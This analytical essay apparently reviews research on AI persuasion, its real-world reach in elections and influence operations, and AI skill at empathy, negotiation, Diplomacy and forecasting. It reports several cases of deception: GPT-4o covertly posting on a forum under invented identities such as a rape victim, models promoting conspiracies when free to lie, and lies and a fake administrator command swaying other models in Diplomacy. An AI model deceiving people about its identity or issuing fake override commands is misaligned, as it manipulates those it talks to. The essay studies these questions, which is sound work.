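The researchers then handicapped the AI by holding it to the debaters' pace and message length. In their first experiment, the debaters had averaged about 51 words and 92 seconds per message, so the software delayed the AI's replies to match their timing. Length was harder to control because the models tended to write more or less than the limit they were given. Each day the researchers adjusted the target to make up for earlier errors, until the average length came close to the debaters'.

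The handicap cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. In a typical seven-turn conversation, that is a drop from about five claims per message to fewer than two.

The average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across all the groups of human and AI persuaders. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and people differed by about a point in either direction, too small to distinguish from zero. False claims predicted the effect about as well as true ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

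This is strong evidence that the volume of information matters, but it doesn't prove that facts alone explain the AI's advantage, because the handicap changed the length, speed and factual content of the messages together. A short message also has less room for an example or for an answer to the listener's second objection. A better test would use an AI that wrote at its usual length and speed but avoided facts, or give human debaters a week to write each reply. Older experiments with single written messages hint at what the second test would show. Speed didn't matter in those experiments, and AI and people were about equally persuasive, but the models were weaker.

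Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* concludes that AI will become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. I'm less sure. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If the relationship is logarithmic, as the researchers modelled it, the next 4 points would take about 114 claims in total, or one every seven seconds over 14 minutes. Few people would read them all, let alone weigh them. AI might still become more persuasive by choosing better facts.

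### A social skill, or knowledge and speed?

These results may mean that AI has overtaken people at a social skill, which would seriously challenge the expectation that such skills will lag. Or AI may win because it knows more and types faster. Its knowledge comes from pretraining and its speed from computer hardware, so neither requires anyone to rate its attempts at persuasion. In that case, the results would be little evidence of how well AI learns to deal with people.

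The handicap experiment supports explanations based on knowledge and speed, and so do experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were free to lie could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

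A model can be warm, flattering and attentive without lying, so if it had persuaded people mainly through social skill, the instruction to be accurate should have reduced its persuasiveness much less. The instruction left it with fewer convincing claims, and it may also have argued less wholeheartedly for something it could no longer support. The psychologist Tom Stafford, whom Techdirt quotes, thinks that persuasion through facts is good news about human reasonableness. That seems half right, because people in these experiments do respond to reasons but can't check 37 of them in 14 minutes.

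The donation experiment is harder to explain this way. Listeners rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They also rated it higher on seven ways of encouraging people to give, although its instructions mentioned only information about what a donation would achieve. The widest gaps were 15.0 points for helping people plan how they would act and 12.6 points for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, both of which are things a good fundraiser does.

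However, ratings are a poor guide to effects. Claude scored higher on all 14 questions, as we would expect if listeners who had a good conversation gave high marks for everything. Long, prompt answers also seem to make a partner appear warmer and more empathetic. When the researchers handicapped the AI in the earlier experiment, listeners' ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 11.8.

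An older contest between GPT-4 and human persuaders, on subjects such as going vegan, shows a similar mixture. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher says that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a person and won people over partly with practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It also agreed with them more often and exchanged more pleasantries, and they found it nicer to talk to. GPT-4 was more persuasive even though people were better at one of the more obviously social parts of the job, asking questions to find out about the listener.

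On balance, knowledge and speed explain most of AI's lead in changing attitudes. The donation result may also reflect some social skill, but we can't say how much, because nobody slowed the AI down in that experiment. The source of the lead matters for forecasts, because an advantage from knowing more facts won't necessarily help an AI judge which ally is about to defect.

### People argue less with a machine

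Part of AI's advantage may come from how people respond when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that took the opposite side. Some participants believed the model was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more.

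When people defend an opinion, they think of new reasons for it, which makes them harder to persuade. Tomaino found that people disagreed less openly with the AI, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their views. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as fixed or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all, so they apparently saw little point in trying to change its mind.

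The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants got a message they couldn't answer. That might be another reason AI has tended to do better against people in conversations than in written messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell listeners whom they were talking to, but many could probably guess, because a person is unlikely to produce five facts in a few seconds. The handicapped AI scored 7.5 points higher for seeming human, so listeners may have argued with it as they would with a human debater. Some of the 4.1 points it lost could therefore reflect more resistance from listeners rather than less information from the AI. The researchers could test this by telling some listeners in both conditions that their partner was an AI.

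If this explanation accounts for much of AI's lead, that part of the lead doesn't come from training. It also might not last, because people may start arguing with chatbots once they get used to chatbots conceding points.

### What remains months later

Five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and AI's from 12.9 to 1.9, which cut AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI kept a larger share of its effect, about 15% compared with about 5% for people, but these percentages could easily change in another sample because the remaining effects are so small.

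The setting also suited AI. The listeners didn't know their persuaders and were paid about £12 an hour to stay in a conversation they might otherwise have closed after one message. The conversations were in text, whereas canvassers normally rely on their voice and face. Hackenburg and colleagues mention research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so the canvassers' handicap may have been small, but nobody has run this contest in person. A message from a friend or a family doctor might also do better than one from a stranger, whether human or AI.

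The contest also did not include the people most famous for persuasion. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals from the most persuasive humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions. The debaters were among the best in the world, but competitive debaters train to impress judges rather than to win over someone who disagrees. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than anyone they tested.

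## Whether persuasion in experiments becomes influence in the world

An AI model could be very persuasive in a single conversation and still influence hardly anyone in an election. In the experiments described so far, the researchers recruited people who were willing to talk and paid them to keep talking. An AI system trying to influence an election first has to get people to open its message, then to trust it, and often to come back for a second conversation. Any change of mind has to last until polling day, despite the other side's messages, and those people then have to go and vote.

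### Tadepalli's argument

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, builds an argument about AI progress in general on the gap between experiments and events. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Persuasion is a "fuzzy" skill, meaning one that is hard to evaluate, but it is a rare case in which we can compare the test results with real events.
2. In tests, the best models persuade people better than the best human persuaders that researchers could find.
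3. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, yet there is almost no sign of it working in the world.
4. The tests are easier than reality. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source.

Therefore, good results on tests of a fuzzy skill may not predict much about performance in practice, and AI's progress on checkable tasks may not extend to the fuzzy parts of other work, such as AI research.

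The conclusion about tests requires only a gap between persuasion in experiments and influence in the world, but the conclusion about AI research also assumes that models fail in the world because they lack skill. They might instead fail because nobody is listening or because AI companies forbid such uses. Or they might be succeeding on a scale too small for anyone to notice.

### From stated opinions to actions

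A study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to real election conditions than most experiments. The researchers had models talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with each model arguing for one of the leading candidates. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

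Tadepalli describes the effects in the three countries as several times larger than those of typical political adverts. But Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the figures for adverts came from earlier experiments, with different participants and settings. The American shift is also less than a third of the 12.9 points that AI produced on British policy proposals, perhaps because people have firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a rule on child benefits. This fits what Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, expects in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still.

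Whereas Lin and colleagues measured what people said about the candidates, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models spent an average of seven minutes urging people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

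Compared with a control group, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation. The effects on signing are at least as large as many found in studies of in-person canvassing, though those studies vary widely.

However, the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few combinations and strategies. The standard formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6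 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

The result for facts is better evidence because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

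Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. Elections depend on both persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, so a model might help a party by getting its supporters to the polls without changing anyone's mind.

This makes it risky to convert AI's lead over human experts, which most of the experiments measured in points of attitude, into votes. But the lead may still be useful, because signing a petition is a real political act, even if it takes only a minute and the researchers had paid the participants.

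### How many people will talk to a political chatbot

In August 2026, a feature in *Science* reported that when researchers offered about 8,000 people a dollar to talk politics with an AI, only 73 had a conversation of any length. The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers ran an advert on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

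The figure reflects one advert from a university, at one price. To judge whether it is low, we need to compare it with other ways a campaign could spend its money, as Chen and colleagues tried to do. They had earlier found that a chatbot conversation and a campaign-style video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. Using the 5 points and the cost of recruiting people, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for YouTube video adverts.

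Simon cites these estimates as a sign that AI has made persuasion cheap, but the comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside a survey, where people can ignore the message. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect.

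If we use the 14%, the video's lasting effect is 0.7 points (5 × 0.14). At 5 cents a view, each persuaded voter then costs about $7 ($0.05 ÷ 0.007), so the chatbot is more expensive. The video can also reach far more people. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which at 0.7 points is about 294,000 votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid Meta advert to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes.

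A simple formula shows why the number of people reached matters so much:

votes gained = people contacted × share who talk × lasting effect of a conversation

The table applies it to a million voters and, like Chen and colleagues, generously counts a lasting change of opinion as a vote. The 1.7% is a response rate that Tadepalli cites from one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections, and the 20% is invented.

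| How the AI reaches people | Share who talk | Votes gained if the lasting effect is 5 points | Votes gained if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online advert offering $1 | 0.9% | about 440 | about 880 |
| A text message from a campaign | 1.7% | 850 | 1,700 |
| An assistant that people already use | 20% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Doubling a model's persuasiveness only doubles the votes, while moving from the advert to the assistant multiplies them by more than 20. Tappin (2025) argues more generally, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that reach varies far more than persuasiveness.

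### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms are Tadepalli's main evidence that AI persuasion has had little effect. Campaigns used AI to make adverts and to exchange text messages with voters.

According to Tadepalli, political advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts and acknowledged that the adverts weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the adverts had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

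This is weak evidence about the skill that the experiments measured. An AI-generated advert shows everyone the same thing and can't reply to an objection, whereas models' clearest lead over people has been in conversation. Many other things affect a midterm election, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts.

Campaign text messages are a fairer test of whether AI persuasion carries over from experiments to the world. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots, trained to sound like a candidate, that can talk with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells a platform for such bots, told NPR that it gives campaigns "a trained AI employee" who can answer questions on subjects such as police reform. Sheeks is describing his own company's product, and his description isn't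 evidence that the bots change votes. Others in the political texting business told NPR that text messages are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. We would need to know how many voters reply to a text from a human volunteer before blaming the AI for the low response rate. The share of respondents who stayed that long is rather high, given that typical conversations in the experiments lasted between about 6 and 15 minutes.

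Tadepalli is right that the midterms show no sign of AI persuasion, but so few people replied that the results would have shown none however good the chatbots were. If a very persuasive chatbot had produced a lasting shift of 5 points among the 1.7% of voters who responded, it would have moved the whole targeted group by 0.085 points (5 × 0.017), about a fiftieth of the polling error.

### Covert persuasion

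Foreign influence operations need no one's permission, and their operators are willing to lie, but Tadepalli argues that they have also failed. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used ChatGPT. The first report scored five of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads among real audiences, and none scored above 2. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

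Tadepalli also cites an anecdote about hundreds of fake accounts that argued online for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts they changed anyone's mind but gives no measurement of their effect.

Operators who have to reply to their own posts have few readers, so their failure is weak evidence of how persuasive the posts would have been to someone who read them. OpenAI's reports also cover only the operations the company caught, and a more careful operation might never appear in them.

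The most striking success outside a laboratory came from researchers in Zurich, whose experiment Linch describes. They had GPT-4o post replies on the ChangeMyView forum without telling anyone. The model's accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, paid raters had put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

Part of the difference may be due to the measure, since OpenAI's raters judged arguments while the people in the Zurich experiment were deciding about their own opinions. But the model in Zurich also invented identities, posing as a rape victim in one conversation and a trauma counsellor in another. Linch considers the experiment unethical and, for that reason, closer to how a malicious AI would behave. The experiment is evidence against the idea that AI persuades only people researchers have paid to listen. But everyone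 who posts on the forum has asked for an argument, so the model didn't have to win their attention.

### Other reasons for a small effect

Campaigns may not have learned to use the technology yet. The contest in which AI beat expert persuaders became public less than five months before the midterms, and consultants need time to find out which uses work. Chen and colleagues expected in 2025 that the risk would grow as more people used chatbots. This explanation will become less convincing if AI still has no visible effect after several more elections.

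AI companies also restrict political persuasion, but unevenly. OpenAI prohibits using its models for political campaigning, and Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots hardly ever refuse to persuade people on mainstream issues. A campaign could use an open model, which no company can withdraw. Restrictions may keep extreme material out of circulation, but they can't explain why persuasion about taxes or wages has had so little effect.

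Persuasion in experiments may also fail to become influence because opponents respond. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a model that had argued for a conspiracy theory, and in an election the other side supplies corrections all the time. They also had participants write mock social media posts, and found that arguing people out of a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what they wrote but arguing them into one had little. A false belief will spread slowly if the people persuaded of it don't pass it on. If two parties use equally persuasive AI, each may change thousands of minds without changing the election result.

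Outsiders such as campaigns and foreign governments have to attract an audience, which is much less of a problem for anyone who controls an assistant that people already consult. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors who gained control of such a system could use people's reliance on it for a mass persuasion campaign. That would put the AI in the last row of the table and give it the trust and repeated contact that a text from a stranger lacks.

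### Forethought's lower estimate

In an assessment for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, Linch asked how persuasive AI is in a broad sense. The definition covers winning people's attention, building relationships, shaping what they want and inventing new ideologies, as well as arguing with them. Linch compares AI with four levels of ability:

- the median person
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
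- the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, clearly better than the best humans in several important ways

Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that AI's skill at persuasion is between that of the median person and the median professional. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range or higher, and researchers may not be getting the models' best performance. But Linch gives more weight to a general impression that AI has had little reach or effect in the world.

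This estimate conflicts less with the experiments than it seems to. A model that is more persuasive than canvassers in a chat window but has never built a political friendship could well rate below the professional level under such a broad definition. Like Tadepalli's argument, the low estimate also depends on effects that would be hard to observe.

Still, Linch's definition exposes a weakness in the reply that models have the skill and only lack an audience. Money can buy part of an audience, however persuasive the buyer is, but getting the rest takes skill. Tadepalli notes that a canvasser has to start talking before the door closes, and a model that can't get a reply to its first text is worse at that part of the job, however well it argues afterwards.

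Winning attention is probably the easiest to train of the skills missing from the experiments. A computer can immediately record whether someone answers a text or keeps watching a video, and it can collect enormous numbers of these records, which is why Karpathy counts watch time as verifiable. A company could use this data to improve a model's opening messages much faster than it could improve the model's effect on votes. There is no similarly quick way to score trust that builds up over months. If AI persuasion becomes influential, we might therefore expect AI to get better at starting conversations well before it gets better at keeping allies.

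Tadepalli's conclusion about tests is sound, because a lead measured among paid listeners is a poor predictor of influence over an election. Nobody seems to have run the experiment needed to test the conclusion that models lack the underlying skill. A campaign could divide a list of voters at random between human volunteers and an AI, have both text from the same number, and count the replies. It could then use American voter records, which show who voted but not for whom, to see whether the volunteers or the AI got more supporters to the polls.

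## Reading people, negotiating and political strategy

Changing a stranger's mind in 15 minutes is only one social skill, and a politician could be poor at it and still hold a government together. Suppose the leader of a small party wants two larger parties to vote for a housing bill. This takes at least four skills:

1. Recognising what others think and feel. The leader has to notice that a colleague's "we'll look at it" means no.
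2. Responding well. The leader then needs a reply that lets the colleague change position without embarrassment.
3. Bargaining. The larger parties will want something in return, and the leader shouldn't give away more than necessary.
4. Building and keeping alliances. The deal has to survive next year's budget, when everyone will have new reasons to break it.

Researchers can score the first skill, recognising feelings, with an answer key, and the third, haggling, by the price agreed. The second needs a human judge, and the fourth, keeping allies, takes a year to assess. If feedback determines how fast models improve, they should get better at recognising feelings and haggling well before keeping allies. This is hard to check because few tests follow any of the four skills from one generation of models to the next.

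### Recognising feelings and responding to them

Older models already came close to ordinary human performance on written tests of emotional understanding. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, GPT-4, released in 2023, approached the average person's score on EmoBench, which tests understanding emotions and applying that understanding. It did not beat people with high emotional intelligence.

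*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on recognising emotions and on staying coherent and empathetic through a conversation. Models that were excellent at the first often failed at the second, and the paper concludes that making models larger may not bring the two skills together. This fits the feedback argument, since emotion recognition can be checked against correct answers. But nearly all the models the paper names came out within a few months of one another, so the test can't show how fast either skill is improving.

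*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a wider range of models, but its measure is doubtful. It uses the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate how often statements about their own feelings apply to them. Groups of students and adolescents averaged between 41 and 45 out of 64. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while four of the smaller models scored 0.

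Larger models score higher on the empathy questionnaire than smaller ones, though still far below people, but these scores may not reflect empathy. Half of the 16 statements are negative and count in reverse, so a person who answered "never" to everything would get 32. A score of 0 therefore looks more like a failure to fill in the questionnaire than a lack of empathy. Companies also train chatbots to deny having feelings, which would lower the chatbots' scores even if they treated upset users well.

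A good test would have people talk to successive models about a real problem and judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. No such comparison seems to exist. The closest evidence is the donation experiment, in which listeners found Claude Opus 4.6 more empathetic than professional fundraisers. That result shows a recent model doing well against people, but not how much it improved on the previous model.

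### Passing for human

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which one was human. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the AI half the time.

| System | Share of conversations in which the participant took it for the human |
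|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, as a baseline without the persona | 21% |

Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. A large part of its advantage over GPT-4o probably comes from its instructions, since GPT-4o wasn't given the persona and did no better than ELIZA, despite being vastly more capable. Without instructions to behave otherwise, a chatbot that answers every question politely and at length is easy to recognize.

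AI may be less able to pass as human in longer conversations. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's original rules more closely and dropped the five-minute limit. Only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and the researchers suggest that short time limits explain the earlier successes. However, they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so either the extra time or the older model could explain the different result.

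Even a clear pass on a Turing test would be weak evidence of political skill, because a model can seem human by making small talk and admitting ignorance, neither of which requires it to understand the other person. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI seemed more human but became less persuasive after the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages.

### Bargaining

Bargaining has a natural score when the two sides have fixed limits. If a seller will take no less than £80 and a buyer will pay no more than £100, they have £20 to divide, and a price of £95 gives the seller £15, or 75% of it. But a seller who gets £95 from a weak bargainer may be a worse negotiator than one who gets £88 from a tough one, so negotiators must face the same opponents to be compared fairly.

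*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) has a good design for testing negotiation. It places a language model in a small simulated market alongside three rivals on the same side, ranging from a weak program to the strongest ones from an earlier tournament. All four face the same four kinds of opponent. Each language model receives its own limits and the full history of its negotiation, and the software blocks illegal offers. The test covers nine models in three size groups, from under 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and each model negotiates for 40 days in each of two roles.

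Such a test can show whether larger models bargain better than smaller ones or than conventional programs, but all nine models are open and small enough to run locally, so it can't show whether this year's best models bargain better than last year's. Speed also affects the results, because a model that repeatedly takes more than 90 seconds to reply forfeits the day.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger competition, in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI agents that then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. A developer can collect bargaining practice on this scale cheaply when no people take part in the negotiations themselves. But because the contestants were competing to write the best instructions, the results are better evidence of how to instruct a negotiator than of which generation of model negotiates best.

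The title of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on the limits of language models as negotiators, distinguishes understanding the other party from bargaining well, two abilities that are easy to confuse. For example, a model might correctly work out that a buyer has to move house by Friday but still offer an unnecessary discount because its training has taught it to be agreeable.

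In real politics, the parties often disagree about what they are bargaining over. The small party's leader might win the housing bill by offering support on an unrelated fisheries vote that nobody had mentioned. A test with one price and two limits doesn't allow this kind of invention.

### Games of strategy and deception

Games test more of these skills at once, and general models did poorly in earlier studies. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 collection of strategy games in which no model matched human performance and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. It also cites a 2025 finding that models did well in games of pure self-interest but struggled to coordinate with others, which is the skill an alliance needs most.

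In social deduction games, some players have secret roles and the others have to expose them by talking. AvalonBench, from 2023, uses one such game to test deception and negotiation. Duffy and colleagues point out that it lacks the long play and shifting coalitions of Diplomacy. The models trained on the game based on Among Us learned to accuse and give evidence, but that experiment compared training methods rather than generations of models. There also seems to be no good record of how successive models perform in the same game with human players.

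The board game Diplomacy comes closest to politics. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player can rarely take ground from a determined opponent without another player's support, so everyone needs allies, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise. The first player to hold 18 of the board's 34 supply centres wins.

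### How Cicero played Diplomacy

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation, at a human level. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it averaged more than double the human players' score and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

Cicero worked in five steps:

1. A model trained on human games predicted what each of the seven players would probably do, given the board and the messages so far.
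2. A planning program looked for better moves for each player, with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make.
3. The program chose Cicero's own move and the move it wanted from the player it was about to write to.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote a message that fitted those two moves.
5. Filters discarded messages that made no sense or would have damaged Cicero's position.

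The penalty in the second step kept Cicero from developing a strategy that didn't fit how people play, as Meta's earlier self-play AI had. Because Cicero stayed close to human habits, it could predict its allies' moves and they could understand its own.

Cicero won mainly because its strategy was better, not because it communicated well, according to a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), cited by Duffy and colleagues. Its success therefore doesn't prove that AI had mastered alliances in 2022. A computer can evaluate moves on a board millions of times without human judgment, so Cicero's strongest skill was also the one with the best feedback. This supports the argument that AI may improve faster at programming than at persuasion.

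Cicero also needed specialised parts and a large collection of games played by people. A general chatbot has neither, so its play is better evidence of whether ordinary training produces strategic skill.

### General models at the same game

By 2025 ordinary models could play complete games without any special training. Duffy and colleagues built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. They then had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The games lasted until the fictional year 1925 at the latest, and the score was

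years survived + supply centres held + years left over after a win

With years counted from 1900, a model that lost its last unit and supply centre in 1910 would score 10. One that survived to 1925 with 12 centres would score 37, and one that won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 53.

Larger models scored higher on average, and the smallest came last. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Strategic play therefore seems to improve with general quality, as optimists about transfer would expect. But the correlation accounts for only about 42% of the variation, and the comparison is mostly between models of different sizes available in mid-2025, so it doesn't measure progress over several years.

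The result is also hard to interpret because doing well against six copies of a weak model may take little diplomatic skill. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some of the differences in score could reflect how well a model followed the rules. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 at Diplomacy. To help separate diplomatic skill from the basic ability to play, it included a test with no negotiation and opponents that never move.

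Duffy and colleagues similarly tried to isolate the effect of negotiation, using two of their best players. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew, while Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was much less popular. o3 led by 0.65 points when negotiation was allowed and by 3.1 points when it wasn't. The researchers suggest that friendly relations limited o3's score by making it less willing to attack its allies.

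That would be an interesting weakness, since politicians sometimes need to abandon an ally, but the evidence for it is thin. The reported p-values (0.79 and 0.021) imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points for the two leads. The leads differ by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the difference could easily be chance.

Instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Models often wasted turns by ordering their units to stay where they were. More aggressive instructions reduced the share of such orders from 58.9% to 24.1% for Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, and raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. If a few paragraphs of instructions can triple a model's wins, a modest gap between two generations of models might only show that one depends less on such instructions.

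In another experiment, different models played Turkey, which every other power initially regarded as an enemy, and tried to improve its relations within one round of talks. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, which rarely worked. A fake administrator command ordering the recipient to obey succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and improved relations by more than twice as much.

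No human player would fall for the fake command. A model trained in such games could become very good at persuading other models with tactics that would fail or backfire in a parliament, just as a model trained to persuade some simulated listeners could learn to repeat itself.

### Why Diplomacy is easier to train on than politics

The board game Diplomacy has nearly everything developers need for reinforcement learning. The rules never change, software can list every legal move, and the final position gives a score that nobody disputes. A complete game between small models costs about $1. Developers can also return to a saved position. Duffy and colleagues replayed single moments 30 to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the computing that full games would have taken.

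A party leader can't replay a failed coalition negotiation, and there is no agreed way to score the result. If a coalition passes a housing bill and then loses the next election, some members will call that a success and others a disaster.

People in politics can also change the players, the available moves and their own goals, all of which are fixed in Diplomacy. They can found a new party, bring in the courts, leak a document or decide that they care about something else.

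Reputation may be the largest difference between Diplomacy and real politics. Cicero's opponents were anonymous, so a player who betrayed an ally could start afresh in the next game. In a parliament, the same few hundred people deal with one another for years, and a member who breaks a promise on housing will find it harder to win votes on fisheries. A model could learn from thousands of separate games that betraying an ally on the last turn helps it win, but politicians still need one another's support after each vote.

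### Forecasting political events

Political strategy depends partly on judging what is likely to happen, and these judgments can be scored. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, and in July anyone can check whether it did. Forecasting is also the only skill in this group for which the performance of successive AI systems is well documented.

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 as of October 2025. That was better than the average member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, who scored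 0.081.

AI forecasting has improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to almost nothing in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, 20 points is roughly the difference between assigning 61% and 50% to the actual outcome. On questions from May to August 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as the news agency AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

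Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third, behind two people, in an earlier Cup. Metaculus's own bots did worse. Among people who answered most of the questions, its Gemini 2.5 Pro bot came 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn, and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 bot came 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. Switching to a newer model made no obvious difference there. The best entries probably owe a good deal to what their builders added, such as better news searches and averaging many forecasts.

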